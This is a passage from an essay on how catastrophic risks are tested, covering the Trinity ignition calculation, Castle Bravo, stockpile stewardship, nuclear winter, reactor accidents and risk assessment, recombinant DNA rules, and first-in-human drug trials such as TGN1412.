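Konopinski and his colleagues compared how fast each newly heated region of air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. The reaction can spread only if the gain is faster. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei in very hot air. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes.

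Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse with each other, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns, roughly its full geometric size, and assumed that every hit caused a reaction. The largest target area measured in experiments that fired neutrons at nitrogen was only about an eighth of a barn. The physicists also assumed that all the energy from a reaction stayed where it was produced.

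Even so, the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the report calls the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter. It reached a low of about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees, several thousand times hotter than the centre of the Sun.

Heating enough air to that temperature would also be extremely difficult. The fast particles from each reaction travel a long way before they stop, so a small hot region would lose them to the cold air outside. According to the report, a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius. That would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, but the Trinity bomb contained only about six kilograms of plutonium. In a very large fireball, the escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry off even more energy, an effect Compton had discovered in the 1920s.

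The report concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But it also describes the argument as complex and lacking satisfactory experimental foundations, and recommends further work. It adds that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to be a worldwide catastrophe. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee built a machine to fire nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen, partly to measure the rate guessed in the report. They could safely test that step in the argument, but not the ignition itself.

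The 1946 report gives no probability of disaster. In 1959, after interviewing Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck published an article saying he had agreed to go ahead because the chance was slightly less than three in a million. The story is popular, but Bethe disputed it.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the forecast yield as 6 to 7 megatons, equivalent to 6 to 7 million tons of TNT. The explosion reached 15 megatons and remains the largest the United States has produced.

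The usual explanation for the miscalculation, given in Brookings' *Castle Bravo the largest U.S. nuclear explosion* and many other accounts, is the bomb's lithium fuel. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but they supposedly treated the heavier lithium-7 as inert. In fact, fast neutrons can split lithium-7 and release tritium too.

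In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024), who work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, say that this explanation is false. They accept that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. Between March and July 1954, the estimate of how readily it produces tritium rose more than sixfold. But when Los Alamos scientists recalculated the explosion with modern programs, they found that lithium-7 contributed little to its power. A scientist at Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, got similar results with Livermore's own programs. Bates and Chadwick suggest that the designers may have misjudged how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme heat and pressure, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

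The detailed calculations are classified, so outsiders cannot check them. But two laboratories using different programs reached the same result, which is stronger evidence than a story repeated from one history to the next. The lesson people had drawn from Bravo for seventy years was therefore probably wrong. The weapons programme could still move on without the right diagnosis because its scientists tested more bombs. Their forecasts remained poor for the rest of that spring. Romeo produced 11 megatons, although the original forecast was about 4, and Koon produced about a tenth of the expected one megaton.

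Fallout from Bravo reached inhabited islands within hours. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US defence department, reports that about 665 islanders received too much radiation and the authorities evacuated three atolls. Forecasters had estimated the fallout by scaling up measurements from a surface explosion in Nevada that was thousands of times smaller. American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, were also in the path of the fallout. The boat's radio operator died that September. The Rongelap islanders went home in 1957, but many later developed thyroid disease, and the community left again in 1985.

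The United States conducted 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, and the people there had little say. The people who lived near the Trinity site had little say either. In The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), Tina Cordova, whose family comes from the area, says that nobody warned residents before or after the explosion.

### Why one calculation held and the other failed

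*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), an essay by a physicist who once worked at Los Alamos, contrasts the two calculations. Nielsen is glad that scientists made their mistake about the lithium and not the nitrogen. He repeats the doubtful explanation of Bravo, but his comparison doesn't depend on it, because equally capable scientists were right about one question and badly wrong about the other.

Bravo's designers estimated the most likely size of the explosion, and such an estimate can easily be too high or too low. Konopinski and his colleagues instead asked whether fusion could ever release energy faster than it was lost, and whenever they were unsure, they assumed the more dangerous case. Their conclusion could still hold despite many mistakes, as long as the combined error did not exceed the safety margin.

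Bravo still shows why such a margin has to be large. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as expected, an error that would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. The ignition argument was stronger than that factor alone, because it used an exaggerated reaction rate and no bomb could have heated enough air. But if it had left out a completely different reaction, exaggerating the rate of the known one might not have made up for the omission.

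The absence of atmospheric ignition during nuclear tests adds little to this, because even the largest bomb tested, a 50-megaton Soviet bomb in 1961, released hundreds of times less energy than the report's worst case requires. The main reasons for confidence are the calculation and the later measurements of nitrogen.

### From explosions to computer models

Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, according to The Korea Times, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The United States conducted about half of the total and the Soviet Union about a third. So many tests let designers learn from failures and correct them, much as rocket engineers do. Some bombs fizzled and others were too powerful, but the designers survived and tried again.

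Weapons testers also discovered effects they had not set out to study. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The burst put out street lights in Hawaii, more than a thousand kilometres away, and left belts of radiation that damaged several satellites. Laboratory work on the bomb's parts would probably not have revealed how vulnerable electrical networks were.

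Public anger over Bravo contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The nuclear powers went on testing underground, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, a doctors' organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Governments then negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

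The treaty still isn't in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and India, have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, the treaty's organisation already runs most of a planned network of 337 sites that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. Its head, Robert Floyd, told Elena Chernenko of the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* in 2026 that the network was more than 90 per cent complete. About 250 experts were then in Namibia to practise inspecting a suspected test site.

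The United States last exploded a nuclear device in 1992 and has since relied on a programme called stockpile stewardship. Every year technicians take apart several warheads of each type and look for cracks, corrosion and other signs of age. Scientists also compress plutonium with ordinary explosives, in amounts or shapes that cannot sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Giant lasers in California reproduce some of the conditions inside an exploding hydrogen bomb. Scientists combine the results in computer models, which they check against records of the old explosions. The directors of the weapons laboratories report each year on whether the country needs to resume explosive testing.

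The scientists look for ways a warhead might fail. A hydrogen bomb's first stage, for example, has to release enough energy to set off the second. If a model predicts 30 per cent more energy than the minimum, and the prediction could be wrong by 10 percentage points either way, the margin is three times the uncertainty. The laboratory would have much less reason to trust the warhead if corrosion reduced the margin to 12 points or new experiments raised the uncertainty to 25.

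The same approach works for equipment around the weapon. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories used rockets to drive a truck loaded with mock weapons into a barrier. They will use the measurements to build a computer model of many other crashes. Two real crashes can show whether the model is badly wrong, although they cannot cover every possible accident.

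In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, found that the country could extend the lives of its warheads for decades without losing confidence in them. The models are most reliable for designs close to those that were tested. A long series of small changes could take a warhead beyond that experience, as small changes did with bridges. Knowledge can also disappear. When the United States refurbished one of its submarine warheads in the 2000s, workers struggled to reproduce a secret material called Fogbank. They found that the original material had worked because of an impurity that its makers didn't know mattered.

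### The dispute over testing in 2026

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy already tests weapons all the time without nuclear explosions.

American officials say that Russia and China have secretly carried out very small nuclear explosions, which both countries deny. Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026) reports that in March a senior official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". He did not rule out underground explosions but said the government had not decided what form a testing programme would take. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the government had taken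 no active steps by September to resume explosive testing, though the White House was probably still exploring its options. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests.

Experts interviewed for Defense News (Losey, *Experts*, 2025) thought a return to full testing would backfire, because other countries would follow and could catch up with American knowledge. The United States has data from over a thousand explosions, while China has carried out only about 45, so China would probably learn more from new tests than the United States would.

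### Nobody has tested a nuclear war

All these explosions tested devices and their effects on the ships, houses, animals and soldiers that governments placed nearby. The nearest thing to a test of nuclear war was a military exercise in September 1954, when the Soviet army dropped an atomic bomb near Totskoye in Russia and sent thousands of soldiers through the area afterwards. The exercise did not include an enemy firing back, a burning city or a leader deciding whether to escalate.

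Deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, depends on how frightened people act with bad information and little time. Governments can study that only in war games. Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy* cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game, as a warning that a limited nuclear war might not stay limited. In the game, small nuclear strikes led to an all-out exchange. The players included senior officers and officials, so the result deserves attention, but one game doesn't show how often real leaders would do the same.

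Actual crises are better evidence, though people disagree about what they show. In October 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine that American ships were harassing near Cuba, reportedly opposed firing a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a warning centre, correctly judged that a report of incoming American missiles was false. Nielsen thinks each man personally prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange. Someone who trusts deterrence could reply that knowing what a nuclear war would do gave both men good reason to be careful, and that other people might have stopped the attack if these two had not. No one can rerun either crisis with a different officer, or compare the Cold War with one in which neither side had nuclear weapons.

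A country could be certain from its test records that every warhead would explode as designed and still not know whether its threats would prevent a war or help start one.

### Nuclear winter

Scientists also rely on models for the worldwide effects of nuclear war. In the Los Alamos paper *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, Reines (1947) estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the Earth's air. Since the 1980s, most of the debate has been about smoke.

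In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from a large nuclear war could block enough sunlight to lower temperatures far inland to between −15 and −25 °C for months, even in summer. They called this nuclear winter. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the warming effect of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model of the whole atmosphere and estimated that summer temperatures would fall by roughly 5 to 15 °C. In newer models, which include the oceans and the upper atmosphere, a large war again causes severe cooling that lasts for years.

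Before a climate model can estimate the cooling, scientists have to estimate how many cities would burn, how much fuel each contains, how much of it would become soot and how high the soot would rise. The height matters because rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the dry stratosphere, more than about ten kilometres up, can stay for years.

Researchers can test some of these steps separately. *Nuclear Winter Source-Term Studies*, a 1980s project for the US defence department, examined whether nuclear weapons would set fire to the vegetation around missile silos. Volcanoes show how the climate responds when particles block sunlight. Large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and made it rise higher, much as the models had predicted. But those fires sent up at most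 about a million tonnes of smoke, while the models of a war between the United States and Russia assume up to 150 million tonnes of soot.

An earlier comparison was less favourable to the theory of nuclear winter. When Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, Sagan and others warned that the smoke might disrupt farming across much of Asia. The smoke stayed mostly in the lower atmosphere and had little effect outside the region. Separate oil-well fires in a desert are very different from a burning city, so the result counts more against the Kuwait forecast than against nuclear winter as a whole.

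The most important disagreement today is about how much soot a burning city would send into the stratosphere. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan fought with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would rise high enough to linger, and found that the world would cool by about 1.25 °C. In 2018 Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos modelled the fires themselves and found that most of the soot would stay low and have little effect on the climate. Robock's group objected that Reisner's team had based its simulated fire on a suburban area with too little to burn.

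Better fire experiments and surveys of what cities contain could narrow the range of nuclear winter predictions, but only a war that burned cities would test the combined prediction at full scale. There is good reason to take nuclear winter seriously after a large war, since even a fraction of the predicted cooling would ruin many harvests. The predictions for a smaller war are much less certain.

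### Small tests of reactors

Reactor engineers could test more of what they feared, because the damage from a reactor accident would usually be regional and they could start with very small reactors. In 1953 and 1954 scientists from Argonne National Laboratory built one in the Idaho desert to see what happened when water boiled inside the core, which contains the fuel. Many people expected boiling to make a reactor unstable. The scientists repeatedly pulled out control rods, which absorb neutrons and hold back the chain reaction. The power rose sharply, the water boiled and the reaction died down by itself. This happened because this type of reactor needs slow neutrons, and steam slows neutrons much less effectively than water does.

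In July 1954 they deliberately destroyed the reactor by ejecting a control rod much faster. The explosion was more violent than they expected and scattered pieces of fuel around the site. The results helped engineers design boiling-water power stations, but did not prevent a similar accident in January 1961, when a worker at SL-1, a small army reactor nearby, pulled its central control rod too far by hand. The reactor exploded, killing all three men there.

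By the late 1960s the main worry about large reactors was a loss of coolant. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after the chain reaction stops, so the fuel can melt if a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. Every nuclear power station therefore had an emergency system to pump in replacement water. In 1970 and 1971 engineers in Idaho tested such a system on a small model with an electrically heated core. Most of the emergency water flowed straight out through the break. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, argued that the model was too unlike a real reactor for the result to apply. They had a point, but for the same reason, a success on the model would not have shown that full-sized reactors were safe.

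The government then finished a larger test reactor near Idaho Falls, with a real nuclear core and about a sixtieth of the power of a commercial reactor. Researchers used it to simulate a series of coolant losses from the late 1970s. In the last test, in July 1985, they let the water drain until an experimental bundle of 100 fuel rods overheated and partly melted. The bundle stayed above 1,800 °C for several minutes before they flooded the core again. The test showed how the fuel broke apart and how much radioactive material escaped, and engineers could check their computer models against the measurements.

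A test that melted down a full-sized reactor would have shown only what happened in one type of reactor after one sequence of events. A core can overheat after a large pipe break, a small leak, a power failure, a fire or an operator's mistake, and each may damage it differently. The test also could not have shown how often such events occur, which was central to the argument about safety.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island shows how hard it would have been even to determine the result. Radiation kept people away from the core for years. It was not until the 1980s that cameras and samples showed that about half of the core had melted and some 20 tonnes had flowed to the bottom of the steel vessel, which held. Many experts had thought the damage was much less severe.

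A full-scale test can also cause the accident that engineers want to prevent. On 26 April 1986, the operators of reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a safety test to find out whether a turbine slowing down after a power failure could run the cooling pumps until diesel generators took over. They had let the reactor fall into an unstable state and switched off several protections. Its power surged, and it exploded.

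### Calculating the chance of an accident

Engineers could not observe enough reactor meltdowns to measure the risk directly, so they used probabilistic risk assessment to calculate it from smaller failures that they could count. An analyst begins with something that might go wrong and lists the safety systems that should respond. The analyst then draws an event tree, a diagram that branches at each system according to whether it works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path through the tree gives the chance of that sequence, and adding up all the sequences that damage the core gives the total chance of core damage.

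Imagine a reactor that loses power from the grid once every twenty years. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, batteries keep some cooling going for several hours, and nine times out of ten the operators restore power before the core overheats. If the diesels fail independently, the yearly chance of core damage from this sequence is

0.05 × (0.02 × 0.02) × 0.1 = 0.000002

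or one in 500,000. The table also shows what happens if the diesels have a shared weakness, and adds a separate sequence in which a flood reaches both of them.

| Sequence | Starting event, per year | Both diesels fail | Power not restored in time | Core damage, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid failure, independent diesels | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Grid failure, 5% of diesel faults affect both | 0.05 | 0.0014 | 0.1 | about 1 in 140,000 |
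| Flood once in 1,000 years | 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |

A modest shared weakness, such as contaminated fuel, makes the first sequence more than three times as likely. The flood is fifty times rarer than a grid failure, but it adds far more risk than the shared weakness because it disables everything at once. An analyst with excellent data on diesel generators could still underestimate the total risk by a factor of 250 by leaving out the flood.

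The first major study of this kind, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen for the American government, appeared in 1975. His team estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers found in 1978 that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the regulators withdrew their support for the study's summary. The Three Mile Island accident two months later partly vindicated Rasmussen, whose team had warned that small leaks and human error were more dangerous than the huge pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators.

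### Predicted and observed accidents

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Three accidents at large power stations have badly damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down in March 2011. This is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged reactor per 4,000. The rate would be higher if it included partial melts in early and experimental reactors.

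At Rasmussen's rate of one in 20,000, we would expect one accident by now. If accidents happen independently, the chance of three or more would be about 8 per cent, so the record is worse than his rate implies but does not clearly refute it. Many later estimates for individual reactors are nearer one in 100,000. If that had been the true average, the chance of three or more accidents would be only about 0.1 per cent.

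Today's estimates could still be right, because Chernobyl's design was unusually dangerous and engineers have since improved most older reactors. But three accidents are too few to measure the improvement. Designers of some new reactors calculate an accident risk below one in a million per reactor per year. By the rule of three, showing this from experience would take about three million reactor-years without an accident, or nearly 7,000 years for a fleet the size of the world's present one.

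### What three accidents changed

Morone and Woodhouse write that Three Mile Island exposed poor management as well as errors in design, maintenance and operation. A valve had stuck open and let coolant escape, but the control room misled the operators into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply. American companies then rebuilt control rooms, trained operators on realistic simulators and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of near misses.

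Chernobyl killed about thirty people within a few months and forced more than 100,000 to leave their homes that year. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, which is usually treatable. Soviet engineers changed the fuel and control rods in the other reactors of that type to make a similar surge much less likely. In 1989, the world's nuclear operators founded an association to review one another's plants, which extended the American approach to countries that had shared little information during the Cold War.

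At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded all but one of the site's diesel generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power. Regulators had assumed that a total loss of power would probably last only hours. Afterwards, many countries required plants to keep portable pumps and generators in protected places, and re-examined the floods and earthquakes that each site might face. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, and Germany decided to close all its reactors.

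*In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) argues that the industry learned less than it should have. Downer describes how experts kept Fukushima from damaging confidence in other reactors by saying that the tsunami was extraordinary, that the company and its regulators were unusually bad, or that the reactors were old. Each explanation implies that the next reactor is safe if it faces a different hazard, has better managers, or has a newer design.

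Downer argues that the causes of the Fukushima accident were neither unprecedented nor unique to Japan. A similar tsunami had struck the same coast in 869, and geological evidence suggested that one came about every thousand years. Other countries have also underestimated earthquakes. In August 2011, one in Virginia shook the North Anna nuclear plant harder than its designers had allowed for. Downer also finds reports of mistakes and rule-breaking by nuclear operators in every country with nuclear power and a free press. People who say that reactors are safe because this tsunami will not recur are assuming that engineers have foreseen every other danger.

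The main opposing view is that Fukushima was preventable. Downer cites a 2012 report from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, which found that the accident revealed no previously unknown fatal flaw in nuclear power. He compares calling the accident preventable to saying that any particular crime could have been prevented, which does not mean that anyone can abolish crime.

The comparison is good, but it doesn't rule out crime or accidents becoming much rarer. The Onagawa power station was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima and also faced a very high tsunami, but its builders had placed it on higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely. So better decisions about a known hazard make a large difference. They help less against a hazard that nobody has thought of, and we cannot tell from three accidents how many such hazards remain.

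### Why reactors teach less than jetliners

The world has about 440 power reactors and more than 25,000 airliners. An airliner can make several flights a day, so a common type can make millions of flights a year in which a rare fault could appear. A reactor runs for months at a time under much the same conditions, so engineers learn little from its normal operation about how it would behave in a severe earthquake. It may also operate for sixty years or more, so engineers wait decades to see how a new design ages, and by then the manufacturer may have stopped building it.

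Reactors also vary more, so the lessons of Chernobyl about control rods mattered greatly to other Soviet reactors of its type but hardly at all to American ones. Each core-damaging accident so far has involved a different kind of reactor and a different cause, so investigators have not been able to compare similar accidents as they did with the Comet crashes.

The industry replies that it doesn't need meltdowns to learn. Reactors use similar pumps, valves and diesel generators, and operators have recorded many thousands of failures in them. Regulators analyse near misses with the same event trees to estimate how close each came to damaging the core. The average American reactor used to shut down unexpectedly several times a year and now does so less than once a year. Many new designs can also cool the core for days with gravity and natural circulation, without electric pumps, and engineers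 can test much of that equipment without nuclear fuel.

This reply is strong for ordinary equipment failures, which cause most near misses and leave plenty of data, but weaker for a flood, an earthquake or an attack that disables many systems together. Standardisation helps with the problem of varied designs, as the French fleet shows, but it also means that many reactors can share the same fault. In late 2021 inspectors found cracks in cooling pipes at the Civaux power station in western France. Operators then had to check similar reactors across the country. At times in 2022, these checks, repairs and routine maintenance left about half of France's 56 reactors out of service.

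## How is biotechnology tested, and where does staged testing run out?

Biologists usually test in stages, moving from contained or small trials to larger ones only after the previous stage has gone well. This has worked for laboratory experiments with recombinant DNA and for most new medicines, because a failure stays in one laboratory or harms a limited number of people. It is much less reliable for organisms that reproduce and spread, because a small release can grow into a large one.

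### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria infected a laboratory worker and started an epidemic, and Berg cancelled the experiment.

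The worry spread to similar experiments. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. The committee asked scientists to put off the experiments that seemed most hazardous, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draw up safety rules, and researchers to hold an international meeting. Scientists observed the pause, although no law required it.

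The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. After four days the participants agreed to continue the pause for the riskiest experiments and to let the others go ahead under safety rules. The NIH, which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines matched containment to the suspected risk. For the more hazardous experiments, scientists needed a sealed laboratory with air locks, showers and equipment to decontaminate the air. They also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside, so that an escape would probably do no harm. The NIH banned six kinds of experiment unless it granted an exception, including growing more than ten litres of altered bacteria, releasing altered organisms outdoors and transferring drug resistance to organisms that cause disease.

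Many people outside the laboratories thought this was too little. In the summer of 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, led a campaign against a new laboratory at Harvard. In 1977 members of Congress proposed sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none reached the floor.

### Creating the worst case on purpose

For recombinant DNA to cause an epidemic, an altered organism had to escape and establish itself in people, animals or the environment, or pass its new DNA to an organism that could. The new DNA also had to make its host dangerous. Scientists could test each step separately.

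They began with *E. coli* K-12, the weakened laboratory strain that most of them used. In at least four sets of studies, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the bacteria, all of which died within a few days. In another study, researchers checked the stools of 64 people who worked with K-12 over two years and never found the strain. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with up to nearly 5 per cent of such workers carrying it, but the feeding studies exposed people to far more bacteria than a laboratory accident would. The evidence had gaps, since antibiotics, starvation and some other conditions can make it easier for bacteria to settle in the gut.

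The NIH also paid for a deliberate attempt to make a dangerous organism. In a high-containment laboratory, scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the altered bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations made the mice ill, and that one did so far less often than the virus itself. In a related experiment, hamsters developed tumours only when the scientists inserted two copies of the viral DNA together. Most biologists concluded that putting viral DNA inside a bacterium made it safer to handle. A few critics replied that the one positive result in mice showed that the technique had created a new route to disease.

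Some worst cases could be assessed by calculation alone. Analysts considered what would happen if bacteria engineered to make insulin escaped, replaced all the normal *E. coli* in a person's gut and produced as much insulin as they could. They calculated that even then the insulin would have little if any effect.

As these results came in, the NIH relaxed its rules. In 1978 it reduced the biological containment required for work with K-12 to the lowest level, and in 1981 it exempted most such experiments from the rules. By the spring of 1982 it no longer banned any category of experiment outright.

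### Why this hazard was unusually testable

Morone and Woodhouse drew their five strategies partly from this case and thought it came closer to a complete system for averting catastrophe than anything else they studied. The NIH protected people against the worst outcome before anyone knew how likely it was. Scientists then tested the gravest dangers first, in the organism they used most. Regulators changed the precautions gradually as the evidence improved, so no single experiment had to prove the whole field safe.

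But they also called it the easiest of their problems because of its testability, the degree to which a hazard can be reproduced under controlled conditions without causing the feared harm. A scientist could create an organism suspected of being dangerous in a sealed room, give it to mice and learn within weeks whether it caused harm, whereas nobody could test a full-sized reactor that way.

Some critics attributed the calm that followed to self-interest. They said scientists spoke freely about the risks until Congress threatened to regulate them, then united to protect their research and their prospects in a new industry. The NIH also both funded and regulated the research. Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest probably played some part. But the Atomic Energy Commission had the same two roles, and experts still argued about reactors for decades. Morone and Woodhouse think the main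 difference was that biologists could check one another's claims by experiment.

That seems right, though the good record is stronger evidence that the research was safe than that the safety system worked. If the altered bacteria were nearly harmless, they would not have caused an epidemic even with careless containment. The case shows that scientists can discover that a feared hazard is small, but not that the same laboratories could have contained a dangerous organism for ten years.

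The tests also provided little evidence about organisms meant to live outdoors. In 1984 a federal judge delayed the first planned release of altered bacteria, which scientists hoped would protect crops from frost. A company sprayed some on a Californian strawberry patch in 1987, with no known harm. The bacteria had to survive outdoors for that trial, so weakening them would have defeated its purpose.

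### The stages of a drug trial

Drug developers start with cells and animals, then move to people in numbered phases. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* (Emens, Butterfield and colleagues, 2016) describes what each phase is for. The group sizes below are typical but vary widely.

| Phase | Typical number of people | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | What dose can people tolerate, and what does the body do with the drug? |
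| 2 | up to several hundred | Does it seem to work, and what are the common side effects? |
| 3 | several hundred to 3,000 | Is it better than a placebo or the existing treatment? |
| 4 | everyone who takes it after approval | What rare or delayed harm does it do? |

The early phases of clinical trials limit how many people a bad drug can hurt, and the later phases can reveal harm too rare to appear in a small group. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, by the rule of three it could still affect up to one patient in 1,000. If ten million people then took the drug, it could injure ten thousand of them, so monitoring has to continue after approval.

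Developers can also merge the phases. The first human trial of pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, began in 2011 and kept adding groups of patients as tumours shrank, until it had treated more than 1,200 people. American regulators approved the drug for advanced melanoma in 2014. The speed helped patients who would otherwise have died waiting, but merging phases leaves less time to notice a problem before more people take the drug.

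### TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412 at a private research unit in a London hospital. The drug was an antibody that switched on T cells, a type of white blood cell, by attaching to CD28, a molecule on their surface. Its developer, the German company TeGenero, hoped it would treat leukaemia and diseases in which the immune system attacks the body.

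*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that six of the men received 0.1 milligrams of the drug per kilogram of body weight and two received salt water. The infusions started ten minutes apart. After about an hour, the six began to suffer headaches, back pain, fever and vomiting. Their T cells were releasing large amounts of cytokines, the chemical signals that drive inflammation. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. All six survived, though *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody engineering, reports that some had permanent injuries.

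Macaque monkeys had tolerated doses 500 times higher. Emens and colleagues explain that it took six years to work out why the earlier tests had been so misleading, and that each had failed for a different reason:

- In humans, the cytokines came from memory T cells, which build up as a person meets one infection after another. Laboratory rodents live in clean rooms and have few of them.
- Macaques do have these cells, but theirs lose CD28 as they mature, so the drug had nothing to attach to.
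- Human blood cells in a dish did not react either, because T cells circulating in the blood lose a readiness to respond that they have in the body's tissues.

Three kinds of evidence were consistent, but none of them included the relevant cells. The Comet's fatigue test had been misleading for a similar reason.

There were also warnings that people could have acted on. Attarwala (2010) notes in *TGN1412*, a review of the case, that some cytokines had risen moderately in the monkeys and that the trial's documents mentioned the possibility of a dangerous cytokine release. The schedule was the plainest mistake. The eight infusions began ten minutes apart, so the last man's started about 70 minutes after the first man's, and the headaches took 50 to 90 minutes to appear. Attarwala reports that the first volunteer was already ill when staff gave the last one the drug. If they had treated one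 man and waited until the next day, they would have injured one person instead of six.

### New rules and a second attempt

The British government asked a panel led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to investigate. The panel's final report made 22 recommendations, according to the BMJ's *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*. They included using broader methods to choose the first dose and giving a new drug to one person at a time, PharmaTimes reported in *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*.

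European regulators issued guidance on first-in-human trials in 2007 and revised it after a drug trial in Rennes, France, in January 2016. One volunteer died and five others went to hospital, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA publishes revised guidelines to reduce risk in first-in-human clinical trials*. Earlier groups had taken lower doses without serious harm, so the danger appeared only at a later step.

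The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) calls for investigators to give each new dose to a single person first, alongside at most one person on a placebo, and to watch both before treating the rest of the group. When the animal evidence is doubtful, investigators can base the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, instead of the largest amount that left animals unharmed. Emens and colleagues say this method would have cut the starting dose of TGN1412 by a factor of 200. Investigators must also state in the protocol, in advance, what will stop the trial, which for healthy volunteers includes a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused.

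Scientists later tried TGN1412 again under a new name, TAB08. They had found that packing blood cells closely together for two days restored the readiness the cells have in the body and made them react to the drug in a dish. At low doses, the drug mostly activated the T cells that calm the immune system. *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells* (Langenhorst, Tabares and colleagues, 2018) describes a new human trial at between a thousandth and a fourteenth of the 2006 dose. The volunteers had no adverse effects, and a cytokine that restrains inflammation rose in their blood.

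So the TGN1412 trial went through the whole cycle of failure and correction. It seriously harmed six men, but nobody else became ill, and scientists had years to find the cause.

### Delayed harm and living medicines

Dosing one person at a time helps only if the harm appears quickly. In the early 1990s, American researchers tested fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than the human one, and a pilot study of 43 patients over two to four weeks had found no sign of liver damage. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, a patient's liver began to fail. The researchers stopped the drug at once, but other patients later developed the same illness. Five people died, and two survived only because they received liver transplants. The drug had become part of the patients' DNA and was damaging the parts of their cells that produce energy.

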